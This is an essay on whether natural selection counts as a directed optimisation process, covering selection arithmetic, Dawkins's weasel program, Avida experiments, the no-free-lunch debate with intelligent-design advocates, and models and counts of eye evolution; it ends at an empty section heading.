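# Is evolution a directed optimisation process? Defining and measuring optimisation without foresight

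## What does it mean to call evolution blind, and what does it mean to call it directed?

Evolution by natural selection is the change in a population over generations that occurs because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Biologists use it to explain organs that look designed, such as the eye. Nobody planned the eye, yet light-sensing organs have appeared in many separate lineages, which is hard to explain if evolution only wanders at random. Some writers therefore call evolution a directed optimisation process. On the most minimal definition, an optimisation process is one that tends to move a system towards states that rank higher on some ordering. Others object that a process is directed only if it has a goal or a plan, or actually maximises some quantity. The two camps agree about most of the biology. Much of their disagreement is about what "directed" requires,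 and people use that word for at least four different claims.

The older explanation of apparent design is that living things had an intelligent maker. Its best-known form is in *Natural Theology* (1802), by the English clergyman William Paley. He argued that anyone who finds a watch can infer a watchmaker, and that living things are at least as intricate as watches. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) quotes his companion argument that there is "precisely the same proof" of purpose in an eye as in a telescope. Charles Darwin once found Paley's reasoning conclusive, but he thought it failed after he arrived at natural selection. Unlike the hinge of a door, he thought, the hinge of a bivalve shell did not need an intelligent maker.

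*The Blind Watchmaker* (Dawkins, 1986) gives a different answer to Paley's question. Dawkins argues that the watchmaker is natural selection, and that it is blind because it has no purpose and no foresight. Foresight here means choosing among options by predicting their consequences. But Dawkins also calls the process "essentially nonrandom", and the mechanism of selection explains how it can be both blind and nonrandom.

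### How natural selection works

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) reviews the standard statements of these conditions, including one by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. His version requires that members of a population vary in their traits, that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population ordinarily changes. An earlier version required fitness itself to be heritable, which Godfrey-Smith points out is too strict. If tall parents have more children in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction.

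The arithmetic is short. Suppose that an asexual organism comes in two types, A and B, and that A leaves 1.02 offspring on average for every 1.00 that B leaves. If p is the share of A in one generation, its share in the next is

p′ = 1.02p / (1.02p + (1 − p)).

The ratio of A to B grows by 2 per cent each generation. If A starts as one individual in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about 350 generations and 99.9 per cent after about 350 more. No step in the calculation refers to any generation beyond the next.

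The figures 1.02 and 1.00 are fitnesses. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism or gene in a given environment. Two genetically identical beetles therefore have the same fitness even if a cow steps on one of them before it breeds. If fitness meant actual rather than expected success, "the fittest survive" would be true by definition.

Luck like the beetle's also changes populations. Genetic drift is change in gene frequencies caused by chance in who reproduces, regardless of fitness. It is strongest when numbers are small, as they always are for a new mutation. If offspring numbers vary around their average according to a Poisson distribution, a single new copy of A has a 36 per cent chance of leaving no offspring, compared with 37 per cent for a copy of B. A 2 per cent advantage therefore makes almost no difference in one generation, and most new mutations disappear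 early whether or not they are helpful. The advantage has a noticeable effect only over many generations, and only if the variant is lucky enough to survive the first few.

Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a fitness landscape, a map from genotypes or traits to fitness, with fitness shown as height. Selection tends to move a population uphill, while drift moves it at random, sometimes downhill. Selection doesn't steer the population towards a higher peak across a valley, because only the local slope affects who reproduces now. The picture is limited because the landscape itself changes when the climate changes or a predator gets faster.

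### What "random" means in "random mutation"

Mutation supplies the variation, and biologists call it random only in the sense that the chance of a mutation occurring does not depend on whether it would be useful to the organism. Some mutations are still far more common than others. Similarly, a loaded die shows six too often, but it is no more likely to show six when the player needs one.

Selection can make random mutations look directed to anyone who sees only the result. The biologist Jon Seger notes in *If mutations occur at random* that helpful mutations seem in retrospect to have occurred where an organ needed them, when in fact they only accumulated there. The human population is so large that each of the three billion base pairs in the genome mutates several times somewhere in the population in every generation, so nearly every single-letter change occurs, including the useful ones.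 Seger gives the example of some adults' ability to digest milk sugar, which arose through several different mutations in and near the same gene, in separate herding populations of Africa and Eurasia. A biologist could perhaps have predicted that people who kept cows and goats would adapt to milk, but nobody could have predicted which mutation would make this possible.

Dawkins observes that most possible changes to a working organ make it worse, which is also a general reason not to credit mutation with the improvement. Anyone who thinks that mutation drives adaptation without selection has to explain why mutations would tend to be improvements. Biologists have tested the randomness of mutation in bacteria since the 1940s, and some claim to have found exceptions, but these are still disputed.

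### Four senses of "directed"

With the mechanism in place, the claims that go under the one word come apart:

- *Biased variation*: useful variants arise more often because they would be useful.
- *Selective retention*: some variants persist or multiply because of the effects they have.
- *A represented goal*: something in the process, or behind it, holds a description of the outcome and steers by it.
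- *A fixed end*: over the long run lineages move towards one particular destination, whatever their circumstances.

Darwinian biologists assert selective retention, which is the core of the theory. They deny the other three, at least as general explanations of adaptation, for different reasons in each case.

The idea that evolution has a fixed end once had many defenders. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, describe how theories of directed evolution gained ground in the decades after Darwin's death, when confidence in natural selection was low. On these theories, life drives itself towards greater complexity, perhaps with humanity as the summit. The philosopher Henri Bergson and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote the most famous versions. Repeated evolution, such as that of eyes, better supports the weaker claim that similar circumstances produce similar results.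 National Geographic's *Eyes, Part Two* reports that surface populations of the fish *Astyanax* have repeatedly invaded caves and gone blind each time, through the same patterns of gene activity. This loss of eyes in the dark is about as repeatable as their evolution in the light.

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it carries a genetic programme for migration, whereas no programme guides evolution to a preset goal. Anatomy supports his view. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes the blind spot. In octopuses and squid, the fibres run behind these cells. Flegr suggests in *Evolution is opportunistic and cannot plan ahead* that the arrangement made no difference when the eye was a few light-sensitive cells, and that by the time it did, reversing it would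 have meant reworking the eye's whole development. A nerve to the giraffe's larynx makes a detour of several metres for a similar reason. An engineer who knew what the eye or the neck would become could have avoided the blind spot and the detour.

Animal breeding often combines selective retention with a represented goal, so the two are easy to confuse. Darwin distinguished breeders with "a distinct object in view" from those who practise what he called unconscious selection, breeding from their best animals with no wish to alter the breed. He wrote that the person who first kept a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never dreamed of the fantail that would descend from it. That person still had a preference, but selection in nature usually happens without one.

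The standard conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heritability and differences in fitness, do not imply that it is blind. Cofnas (2024), in *Natural selection requires no teleology in addition to heritable variation in fitness*, argues that artificial selection also meets these conditions, and that evolution could meet them even if an intelligent designer or a forward-looking force guided it. He proposes a fourth condition to exclude such cases. Whether or not the definition includes that condition, the absence of foresight is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as the structure of the retina.

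Some biologists think denials that evolution is directed go too far. Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, list targeted mutation, epigenetics, cultural change and niche construction (how organisms remake their surroundings) among the routes to directed change, and they call organisms "one-eyed watchmakers". They are wrong to say that Dawkins used the watchmaker to argue for nothing but blind chance, since he calls chance "a minor ingredient in the Darwinian recipe" and cumulative selection the main one. The rest of their case is more serious, because organisms do have goals, and what they do affects which variants survive. *Evolution sees* makes a related point, that "blind" was a fair description only until evolution had produced sensors and eyes. But an animal that chooses its mate or burrow carefully is pursuing its own ends, and neither it nor anything else in the lineage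 has a plan for what its descendants will look like in a million years.

### Optimisation without an optimiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *An Alien God*, accepts all the Darwinian denials but still calls evolution an optimisation process. "Mutation is random, but selection is non-random," he writes, meaning that the way genes build organisms correlates with the number of copies of those genes in the next generation. The effects of that correlation accumulate over millions of years. He says that no "Evolution Fairy" surveys nature and decides what would be a good idea. Each breeding population also evolves separately, which is why foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits and rabbits seem well designed to escape foxes. He still places evolution closer to a designing god than to television static.

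His companion essay, *The Wonder of Evolution*, gives a reason to want a concept of optimisation that does not assume a mind. If every design needed a designer, the designer would need one too, and the regress would never stop. Evolution stops it by being "stupid and inefficient and working anyway". On this account, the first molecule to copy itself arose by accident and probably copied itself badly, and selection could start only once there was copying.

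### Is evolution only an observation about survivors?

*Evolution is an observation, not a process*, a dialogue posted in 2024 on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes the blunter view that there is no process at all. One speaker asks what evolution is supposed to optimise and rejects each answer. If it is the number of individuals, 30 billion chickens beat 8 billion humans, and 20 quadrillion ants beat both, though the ants belong to thousands of species. If it is the quantity of genetic material, a person would rank below the same weight of water fleas, which have about 25 per cent more genes. Power over the environment fails too, because mitochondria gave up independent life to live inside larger cells and are now in most living things. The speaker concludes that there is no optimisation pressure, only molecules and selection bias, because anyone looking at life today sees the descendants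 of whatever survived.

This point has some merit. McInerney, in *Why Evolution Looks Like a Genius Is At Work*, likewise warns that we see only the survivors, which makes the fit between creatures and their world look more impressive. The idea is also older than Darwin. Paley raised the suggestion that the present world is the "relict" of a vast variety of forms, of which the defective ones perished, but only to reject it.

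However, the relict picture fails as a complete account. Selection bias is a fault in a sample, and it goes away when the observer counts everything, which is nearly possible in a laboratory culture of bacteria. Futuyma (2004) describes two mutations in one gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which experimenters grew in separate cultures alongside the normal version. One mutation became rarer and the other more common because of their effects on how fast the cells divided. Drift alone would make a mutation more common in some cultures and rarer in others. Futuyma takes consistent change across cultures as the sign of a nonrandom cause, and that cause would operate even if nobody looked at the cultures. The relict picture also leaves out inheritance. It describes the sifting of ready-made forms, whereas in natural selection the survivors of each round breed and the next round acts on their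 offspring.

Selection compares variants within a population in a given environment. It does not rank species such as chickens and ants against each other, so there is no reason to expect an overall winner. In reply to the claim that everything is really just molecules, one commenter said that the same is true of any physical process that anyone would call optimisation. The dialogue's author conceded in the comments ("I think I'm wrong about this"), but was still right to demand that anyone who calls something an optimisation process say what it optimises.

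Philosophers of biology also disagree about whether differences in fitness cause evolutionary change. Matthen and Ariew (2002) question one standard view, on which variation in organisms' overall competitive advantage is a cause of such change. But selection can be a cause even if fitness is not a force. *Trait-centered vs fitness-centered definitions* discusses a definition on which selection occurs when organisms differ in some trait and that difference causes some of them to reproduce more than others. The *E. coli* cultures meet this definition because the mutations changed the rate of cell division.

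### What turns on the choice of words

In a letter to Darwin in July 1866, his ally Alfred Russel Wallace complained that the term "natural selection" made readers imagine an intelligent chooser. Nature, he wrote, does not so much select special variations as exterminate the most unfavourable ones. He preferred Herbert Spencer's "survival of the fittest", a change of wording that would not have altered any prediction about which variants would spread. Darwin saw the force of the complaint, but he replied that Spencer's phrase could not serve as a noun governing a verb, and he still saw some advantage in a term that linked natural selection to selective breeding (both letters are published by the Darwin Correspondence Project).

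The word "directed" is just as harmless when the speaker has said which ordering the process moves things along. It misleads when the speaker leaves the ordering unstated and the listener supplies one. The biologist George Williams remarked that many people think rattles grow on rattlesnakes' tails for the benefit of humans. Genes for building a rattle can spread only if the rattle helps copies of those genes, so a rattle that helped only passers-by would not spread. Yudkowsky's example is the old elephant that starves once its last set of teeth has worn out. If evolution were directed towards the good of elephants, one would expect a quicker and less painful death. But an elephant past breeding leaves the same number of descendants however it dies, so selection does not favour a gentler death.

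## How can a search without foresight find a small target?

Selection moves a population along some ordering, but that alone does not explain how the population gets far enough to produce an eye or a wing. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of an organ's parts work, so blind variation would almost never produce a working organ in a single attempt. Dawkins argues in *The Blind Watchmaker* that natural selection is cumulative, meaning that each round of variation starts from the survivors of the previous round. He contrasts this with single-step selection, in which every attempt starts from scratch.

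### The weasel program

Dawkins illustrates the difference with a monkey at a typewriter that has only 26 capital letters and a space bar. The monkey has to type a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, strings of that length. One attempt is therefore about as likely to succeed as 133 fair coins are to all land heads, and picking out the phrase takes about 133 bits of information. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10³⁰ years to find it by single-step selection.

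His program works differently:

1. It starts with a random string of 28 characters.
2. It makes many copies of the string, with a small chance of copying errors.
3. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target phrase and discards the rest.
4. It copies that string in turn, and repeats the cycle until the phrase appears.

In the run that Dawkins printed, the string read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL after 30 generations, and the phrase was complete after 43. The copying errors were blind, since a wrong letter was no more likely to turn into the right one than into any other. Dawkins describes no rule that locks correct letters in place. When a copy loses a correct letter, another copy is usually selected instead.

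The arithmetic is easier in a simplified version. Suppose that the program picks one character at random, changes it to one of the other 26 symbols, and keeps the change only if it produces a new match. When k characters are wrong, the chance of an improvement is k/28 × 1/26, so the next improvement takes (28 × 26)/k tries on average. From a string with every character wrong, the average total is

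28 × 26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,860 tries.

The waiting times for the 28 letters add up, whereas in single-step selection the probabilities multiply because all 28 letters have to be correct at once.

The difference comes from scoring partial matches. If the program gave a string a score only when the whole phrase was correct, a string with 27 matches would rank no higher than a string with none, and the program would be no more likely to keep it. The search would again take something like 10⁴⁰ tries, even with the same copying and mutation rate.

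### The phrase is in the program

The program can score a partial match only because Dawkins had already typed in the phrase. Its success therefore seems to depend on human foresight. It also has a represented goal, which of the four senses of "directed" is the one Darwinians most want to deny. Dawkins himself called the model "misleading in important ways", because it judged each string by its resemblance to a distant ideal. "Life isn't like that," he wrote. In nature the criterion is always short-term, either survival or reproductive success.

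Critics of Darwinism have made the objection more precise. In *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper*, Dembski (2010) presents work in which he and three co-authors treat the scoring rule as an oracle, a source that answers questions about proposed solutions. The search extracts information by querying the oracle repeatedly, and the programmer's job is to write a search that does this efficiently.

That is a fair description of the weasel program. An oracle that reports how many characters match returns a number from 0 to 28, which carries at most log₂ 29, or about 4.9 bits. Even a perfect strategy would need at least 28 queries to identify the phrase reliably. An oracle that answered only "right" or "wrong" would nearly always answer "wrong", ruling out just one string each time.

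The weasel program shows that cumulative selection is enormously faster than single-step selection when near misses score better than distant ones, but it is not evidence that near misses score better in nature.

### Digital organisms without a final design

A later experiment used no finished phrase. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In their software, Avida, each organism's genome is made of 26 kinds of instruction. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself and 35 did nothing. Every population started with 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor.

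The organisms competed for the energy they needed to run their instructions. They could get more by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits, and harder functions earned more. The simplest doubled an organism's rate of energy intake, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest of the nine functions.

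The researchers decided which outputs would earn energy, but they did not specify a genome, and the software never compared an organism with a finished program. They then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and the simpler functions, minus one or two | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

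The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU because they earned no reward for simpler functions. Too few trials can't explain the failure, since they tested more genotypes than the populations in the first row, on average 21.5 million against 12.2 million, though both numbers are negligible beside the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length. The lack of a specified goal can't explain it either, because EQU earned a reward in every regime. The middle row covers 36 different regimes, and EQU evolved at least once in each of them, so no particular simpler function was indispensable.

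The software also recorded complete family trees. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first organism to perform EQU had a genome of 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. The populations that evolved EQU did so with many different genomes, after 51 to 721 steps.

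One of the harmful steps helped produce EQU by chance, though it could be mistaken for foresight. Step 110 knocked out a simple function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and step 111 produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary in that genome. Selection had not favoured the mutation for its later benefit. Only two organisms ever had the damaged genotype, and step 111 happened to occur before selection had eliminated it.

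Such luck is probably rarer in nature. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) point out that a harmful mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s lasts about 1/s generations. If it arises at rate μ₁ and the mutation that rescues it arises at rate μ₂, favourable pairs accumulate at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s, compared with μ₁ for single favourable mutations. If both mutation rates fall a thousandfold, single steps become a thousand times rarer and pairs a million times rarer. Mutation rates are high in Avida, and most real organisms, with their lower rates, would seldom get such pairs.

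Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good defence of the theory, since Darwin never claimed that complex organs could evolve without useful intermediates. It does not settle whether real organs had such intermediates, because the experimenters chose rewards that rose with difficulty, and Barton and Zuidema stress that EQU depended on the fit steps those rewards allowed. That question has to be investigated organ by organ, and the eye is the best-known case.

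### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

Some critics think that mathematics settles the matter against Darwin in advance. They rely on Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The setting is a finite set of candidates and an objective function f, a rule that gives every candidate a score. A search algorithm a tries one new candidate after another, and may use all the scores it has found so far to pick the next. After m different candidates it has produced a list of scores, d. The basic theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

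Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible objective function. Averaged in this way, all algorithms perform equally well. An algorithm that climbs hills is no better at finding a high point than one that descends them, and neither beats random search.

This result is less strange than it sounds, because averaging over all functions amounts to giving each candidate an independent random score, as the mathematician Häggström (2007) shows in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. Suppose there are three candidates that can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. If a search tries the first candidate and finds a 1, four functions remain. The second and third candidates each score 1 in two of those four, so the first score doesn't help in choosing which to try next. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled pack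 spread face down on a table, where no order of turning the cards is better than any other.

An algorithm can still do well on the problems it actually meets. If some functions are more probable than others, its performance depends on the weighted sum

P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f).

Wolpert and Macready interpret this sum geometrically as a measure of how well the algorithm is aligned with its problems. Some uneven weightings still leave all algorithms equal, for instance when a fixed set of scores is assigned to the candidates at random. A changing objective function does not necessarily help, because one of the theorems covers functions that change over time. An algorithm gains an advantage only when the scores it has already sampled help predict the rest, and it uses them in a way that fits that relationship.

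Wolpert and Macready also warn that the existence of structure in a problem does not by itself justify choosing a particular algorithm, because one has to know what the structure is. Their warning applies to an engineer who must justify a choice before seeing the results. It does not imply that an algorithm nobody chose, such as natural selection, will fail, and they allow that an algorithm may match a problem by chance.

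### Does success show that someone supplied information?

William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things could only have come from an intelligent cause. In Häggström's summary of Dembski's book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski first argues, correctly, that blind search could never find the genome of a complex animal. He then uses the no free lunch theorems to argue that no other algorithm can be expected to do better, unless someone has fitted the algorithm to the landscape or vice versa.

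Häggström replies that real fitness landscapes are nothing like the random ones in the theorem. If fitness were independent from one genome to the next, changing a single DNA base would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. Given the human mutation rate, none of us would be alive. In reality, a fit organism with one changed base is usually still fit. Similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. He calls this clustering, and it makes local search better than blind search. He sees no need for a designer to explain it, since similar causes have similar effects throughout nature.

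Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later restated the argument in terms of what they call active information. If a blind search hits a target with probability p, and the search under study hits it with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p). It is closely related to optimisation power, which also expresses improbability under a baseline in bits. Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, gives the active information for the weasel program as about 124 bits, since blind typing needs about 10⁴⁰ tries and one version of the program needs about 728.

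With Winston Ewert, they then asked how hard it is to find a good search. Averaged over all possible searches, the chance of success is only p, so at most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with probability q or more. If p is one in a million and q is one half, at most two searches in a million are that good, and picking one of them takes about 19 bits of information, as much as the search appears to have gained. Dembski and his colleagues infer that a successful search got its information from outside, and ultimately from a designer.

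In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English object that this argument counts as searches even processes that ignore fitness or seek out the least fit genomes. Any process that favours fitter variants is already exceptional among these processes. They imagine a creature with a genome of 1,000 bases, which has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. In each generation the creature moves to its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than it is. The target is the single fittest genome. From a random start, one step makes success about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw, because the creature succeeds if it starts on the target or next to it. This comes to about 11.6 bits of active information on any landscape. When English simulated the creature on a landscape with random fitness values, it typically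 stopped on peaks fitter than 99.98 per cent of all genomes.

These numbers are weak evidence that climbing helps, because random sampling would do about as well. The creature inspects 3,000 neighbours at every step, and drawing 3,001 genomes at random and keeping the fittest would give the same chance of hitting the target. The best of 5,000 random draws would also beat about 99.98 per cent of genomes. This is to be expected, because a noise landscape is the case that the no-free-lunch theorems average over. The example still counts against Dembski's inference, because trying several variants and keeping the best yields active information even on a landscape that nobody has arranged to be helpful.

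Much larger gains need a smoother landscape. If each base contributed to fitness separately, the same creature would reach the summit from any starting point within 1,000 steps. Felsenstein suggests that ordinary physics makes landscapes fairly smooth, because most things interact only weakly with most other things. Moving a pebble in his back yard does not rearrange the trees and fences, and similarly, most small changes to a genome do not alter everything about the organism.

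Ewert answered that his critics had not disputed any of the theorems, and Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) agrees. The critics dispute the step from the theorems to a designer. Active information measures how much better a search does than the baseline, but it does not identify the cause of the improvement. In the weasel program the cause was a phrase that Dawkins typed in, and in Avida it was partly a table of rewards. In nature it may be the regularity of physics. Felsenstein and English reasonably leave the question of why physics is so regular to cosmologists. Felsenstein also notes that a designer who had only made the landscapes smooth would have left natural selection to make the organisms.

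### How well suited does the landscape have to be?

Even if physics rules out objective functions that are pure noise, the search may still be hard. *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jeavons, 2022) argues from the experience of computer scientists that evolutionary algorithms succeed only after a good deal of tuning, and only on problems with suitable properties. The weasel program's objective function is unusually easy to optimise because each letter contributes to the score separately, so every string has a path of at most 28 improving steps to the phrase. Most objective functions are not like this. If the program scored strings by how plausible they were as remarks by Hamlet, most strings and all their neighbours would score zero, and the scores would give the search no direction.

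Even where there are slopes, they may lead to the wrong place. In Jeavons's example, once a key fits its lock, almost any change to one of them alone makes the mechanism worse, so a crude lock is a local peak that small steps cannot leave. On some other landscapes, every step is an improvement, but the path to the nearest peak is too long for any population to finish in a feasible time. He cites Artem Kaznatcheev's proof that such landscapes exist, though nobody yet knows how common they are. Jeavons concludes that evolution requires considerable fine-tuning, which he thinks strengthens the case for design.

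He is right that selection alone guarantees very little, and the Avida populations that earned energy only for EQU are a clear example. But the comparison with software has a weakness. Programmers count an algorithm as a failure if it stops at a mediocre answer to the problem they want solved, while evolution has no assigned problem. As Felsenstein and English point out, a species can flourish without ever coming near the fittest possible genotype. A lineage stuck on a low peak stays there for as long as it can survive, and the backwards vertebrate retina may be an example.

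Local peaks may also be less of a trap than drawings of hills suggest. Barton and Zuidema note that real genomes can change in very many directions, which makes it more likely that at least one of them leads to higher fitness. But they add that population genetics can predict how a population will move only once the fitnesses are known, and those have to come from developmental biology and ecology. How much tuning evolution needed is therefore an empirical question that the mathematics of search does not settle.

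Two changes to the set-up separate what the landscape contributes from what selection contributes. Randomly reassigning fitnesses among genomes, while leaving mutation and selection unchanged, would make climbing no better than random sampling with the same number of trials. Making reproduction independent of fitness, while keeping the landscape, would leave only mutation and drift. Cumulative selection needs differences in fitness and some resemblance in fitness between neighbouring genomes, and neither requires prediction.

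According to Felsenstein, Dembski and Marks hold that natural selection transfers information from the fitness surface into the genotype rather than creating it. A Darwinian can accept much of this. The shape of the surface depends on facts such as how light travels and how proteins fold, and organisms that fit those facts leave more descendants whether or not anyone arranged the facts.

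## How reliably does evolution produce eyes?

Darwin admitted in *On the Origin of Species* that the difficulty of believing natural selection could form a perfect eye was "insuperable by our imagination". He thought the difficulty would lose its force if there were a series of eyes from simple to complex, each useful to its owner. Such a series would show that selection can produce an eye, but to judge how reliably it does so, we also need to know how often.

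### A path from a flat patch to a lens

Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger worked out such a series in *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994). They began with a flat patch of tissue in three layers: a transparent protective layer, a layer of light-sensitive cells and a layer of dark pigment. A patch like this registers how bright the surroundings are but gives almost no information about where the light comes from. Nilsson and Pelger then altered the patch a little at a time and calculated how fine an image each version could resolve:

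1. The patch sinks into a cup, whose rim shades the receptors from some directions.
2. Once the cup is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing the opening sharpens the image more than further deepening would, and the eye comes to resemble a pinhole camera.
3. A narrow opening lets in little light. A region with more protein, which bends light more strongly, forms in the opening and gradually becomes a focusing lens.

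Each change along this path made the calculated image sharper. If a sharper image means higher fitness, a population can follow the path without ever losing fitness.

They measured the length of the path in steps of 1 per cent change. Doubling a length, for example, takes about 70 steps, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. The whole series took 1,829 steps. Since 1.01¹⁸²⁹ is about 80 million, that is enough change to stretch a structure one millimetre long to about 80 kilometres.

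The speed comes from a standard formula in the genetics of breeding. The proportional change in a trait per generation is

R = h² × i × V.

Here h² is heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit. The selection intensity, i, is the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population, in standard deviations. V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Nilsson and Pelger chose low values for selection and variation: h² = 0.5, i = 0.01 and V = 0.01. Suppose that the cups in a population are 100 micrometres deep on average, with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. The animals that breed then have cups 0.01 micrometres deeper than average, and their offspring keep half of that advantage. The change is 0.005 per cent per generation, far too small for anyone to notice, and the number of generations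 for the whole path is

n = ln(80,000,000) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000.

With one generation a year, a lens eye would take less than half a million years to evolve. This time is roughly inversely proportional to each of the three values, so if selection were ten times weaker, the eye would take about 3.6 million generations. That is still short compared with the 500 million years or more that animals have had eyes.

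*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger built a theoretical model, though popular accounts often call it a computer simulation of evolving eyes. The pair calculated the optics of a series of shapes and then divided the total change by an assumed rate. Their model contained no population, mutations or animals that died or bred.

Nilsson and Pelger's calculation leaves out much of what could go wrong. It assumes that the population already has photoreceptors and pigment, that suitable heritable variation is always available, and that selection favours a sharper image in every one of the 364,000 generations. It also leaves out the nerves and behaviour that an animal needs to make use of a sharper image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, a conference abstract, describes a tool for varying the model's assumptions, and its preliminary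 analyses support the original estimate. But changing the selection intensity does not show whether selection would keep favouring sharper sight at all. Nilsson and Pelger did establish that the optics pose no barrier and that the time required is short. This answers the question that the Avida experiment left open about useful intermediates, for one part of one organ.

### Eyes that evolve in simulated worlds

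Nilsson co-authored a real simulation three decades later. In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues evolved simulated agents that move around a virtual world and see it only through their eyes. A genome specifies the number, position and structure of the eyes. Each lineage begins with a single eye containing one photoreceptor. During its lifetime, each agent learns by trial and error how to act on what it sees. The simulation then scores the agents, favours the genomes of the better ones and produces new variants.

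The researchers ran this process on two tasks, five times each. In the navigation task, agents scored higher for getting through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. By generation 50, most of them had about seven small eyes spread around the body, with four photoreceptors in each. In the detection task, agents had to choose a "food" sphere from among similar "poison" spheres. They evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each. Both tasks had the same starting point, so the difference in the eyes came from the task.

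Insects that fly through cluttered surroundings usually have compound eyes, in which each unit contributes a single point to the image. In the navigation task, some early agents had eyes like that, but later generations replaced them with fewer and larger units, similar to those of the Strepsiptera, an unusual group of parasitic insects. Tiwary and colleagues suggest that their model lacks some of the effects that make compound eyes successful, such as the way many small units pack together.

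A further experiment on the detection task held the eyes' layout fixed and let only the pupil change. The pupils shrank until the eyes were almost pinholes, and performance stopped improving because smaller pupils made images darker as well as sharper. After 30 generations the researchers also allowed changes to an optical element in the pupil. At first its random shapes made performance worse. Between generations 30 and 50 the shapes became slightly convex, and later they became focusing lenses behind wider pupils. The score measured only how well the agents found food, not the quality of their lenses.

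This experiment is stronger evidence that selection for behaviour can build optics than the 1994 calculation was, because agents with bad eyes actually got low scores and the researchers did not lay out the intermediate stages. The test still favoured the evolution of eyes. The researchers wrote the scoring rules, gave every lineage a working photoreceptor, and supplied an adjustable optical element just when the pinhole eyes had stopped improving. Their search algorithm also adjusts the spread of new variants according to which earlier variants did well, and biological mutation has no known general equivalent. Lenses evolved because they helped and the genome could make them, but the experiment does not show how often an animal's tissues would offer the same opportunity.

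### How many times have eyes evolved?

In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr compared the fine structure of light-sensing organs across the animal kingdom and concluded that these organs had arisen separately in at least 40 lineages, and possibly 65 or more. They had no DNA sequences with which to reconstruct the family tree. Most statements that eyes have evolved "dozens of times" are based on their estimate.

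Later researchers have used genetic data to recount how many times eyes evolved in some groups. Picciani, Kerlin and colleagues (2018), in *Prolific Origination of Eyes in Cnidaria with Co-option of Non-visual Opsins*, studied the cnidarians, which include jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. They counted any region of photoreceptor cells next to pigment cells as an eye, then built a family tree of 1,102 species and estimated which ancestors had eyes. The ancestor of the whole group almost certainly had none. Their most cautious count was eight separate origins, and their most generous was 16. Salvini-Plawen and Mayr had suggested only four or five for the same animals. A follow-up by Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025), *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, gives at least nine origins.

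These counts depend on how easily lineages lose their eyes, because a few early origins followed by many losses could leave the same scattered pattern among living species. Picciani and colleagues tested fewer than eight origins against eight or more, and the data overwhelmingly favoured eight or more under several assumptions about the rates of gain and loss. The anatomy also supports multiple origins, because the eyes differ more than we would expect if they had all been inherited from one ancestral eye. A box jellyfish has eyes with a cornea, a lens and a layered retina. The small jellyfish *Cladonema* has a lens made from extensions of its pigment cells, and *Leuckartiara* has only a flat spot in which pigment cells and receptors alternate.

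The number of times eyes are counted as having evolved depends as much on the definition of an eye as on the evolutionary tree used. A pigmented spot that detects the direction of light counts as one origin, and so does a box jellyfish's lens eye. Eyes that form images with a lens have evolved far fewer times than the headline figures for all eyes.

### Independent at which level?

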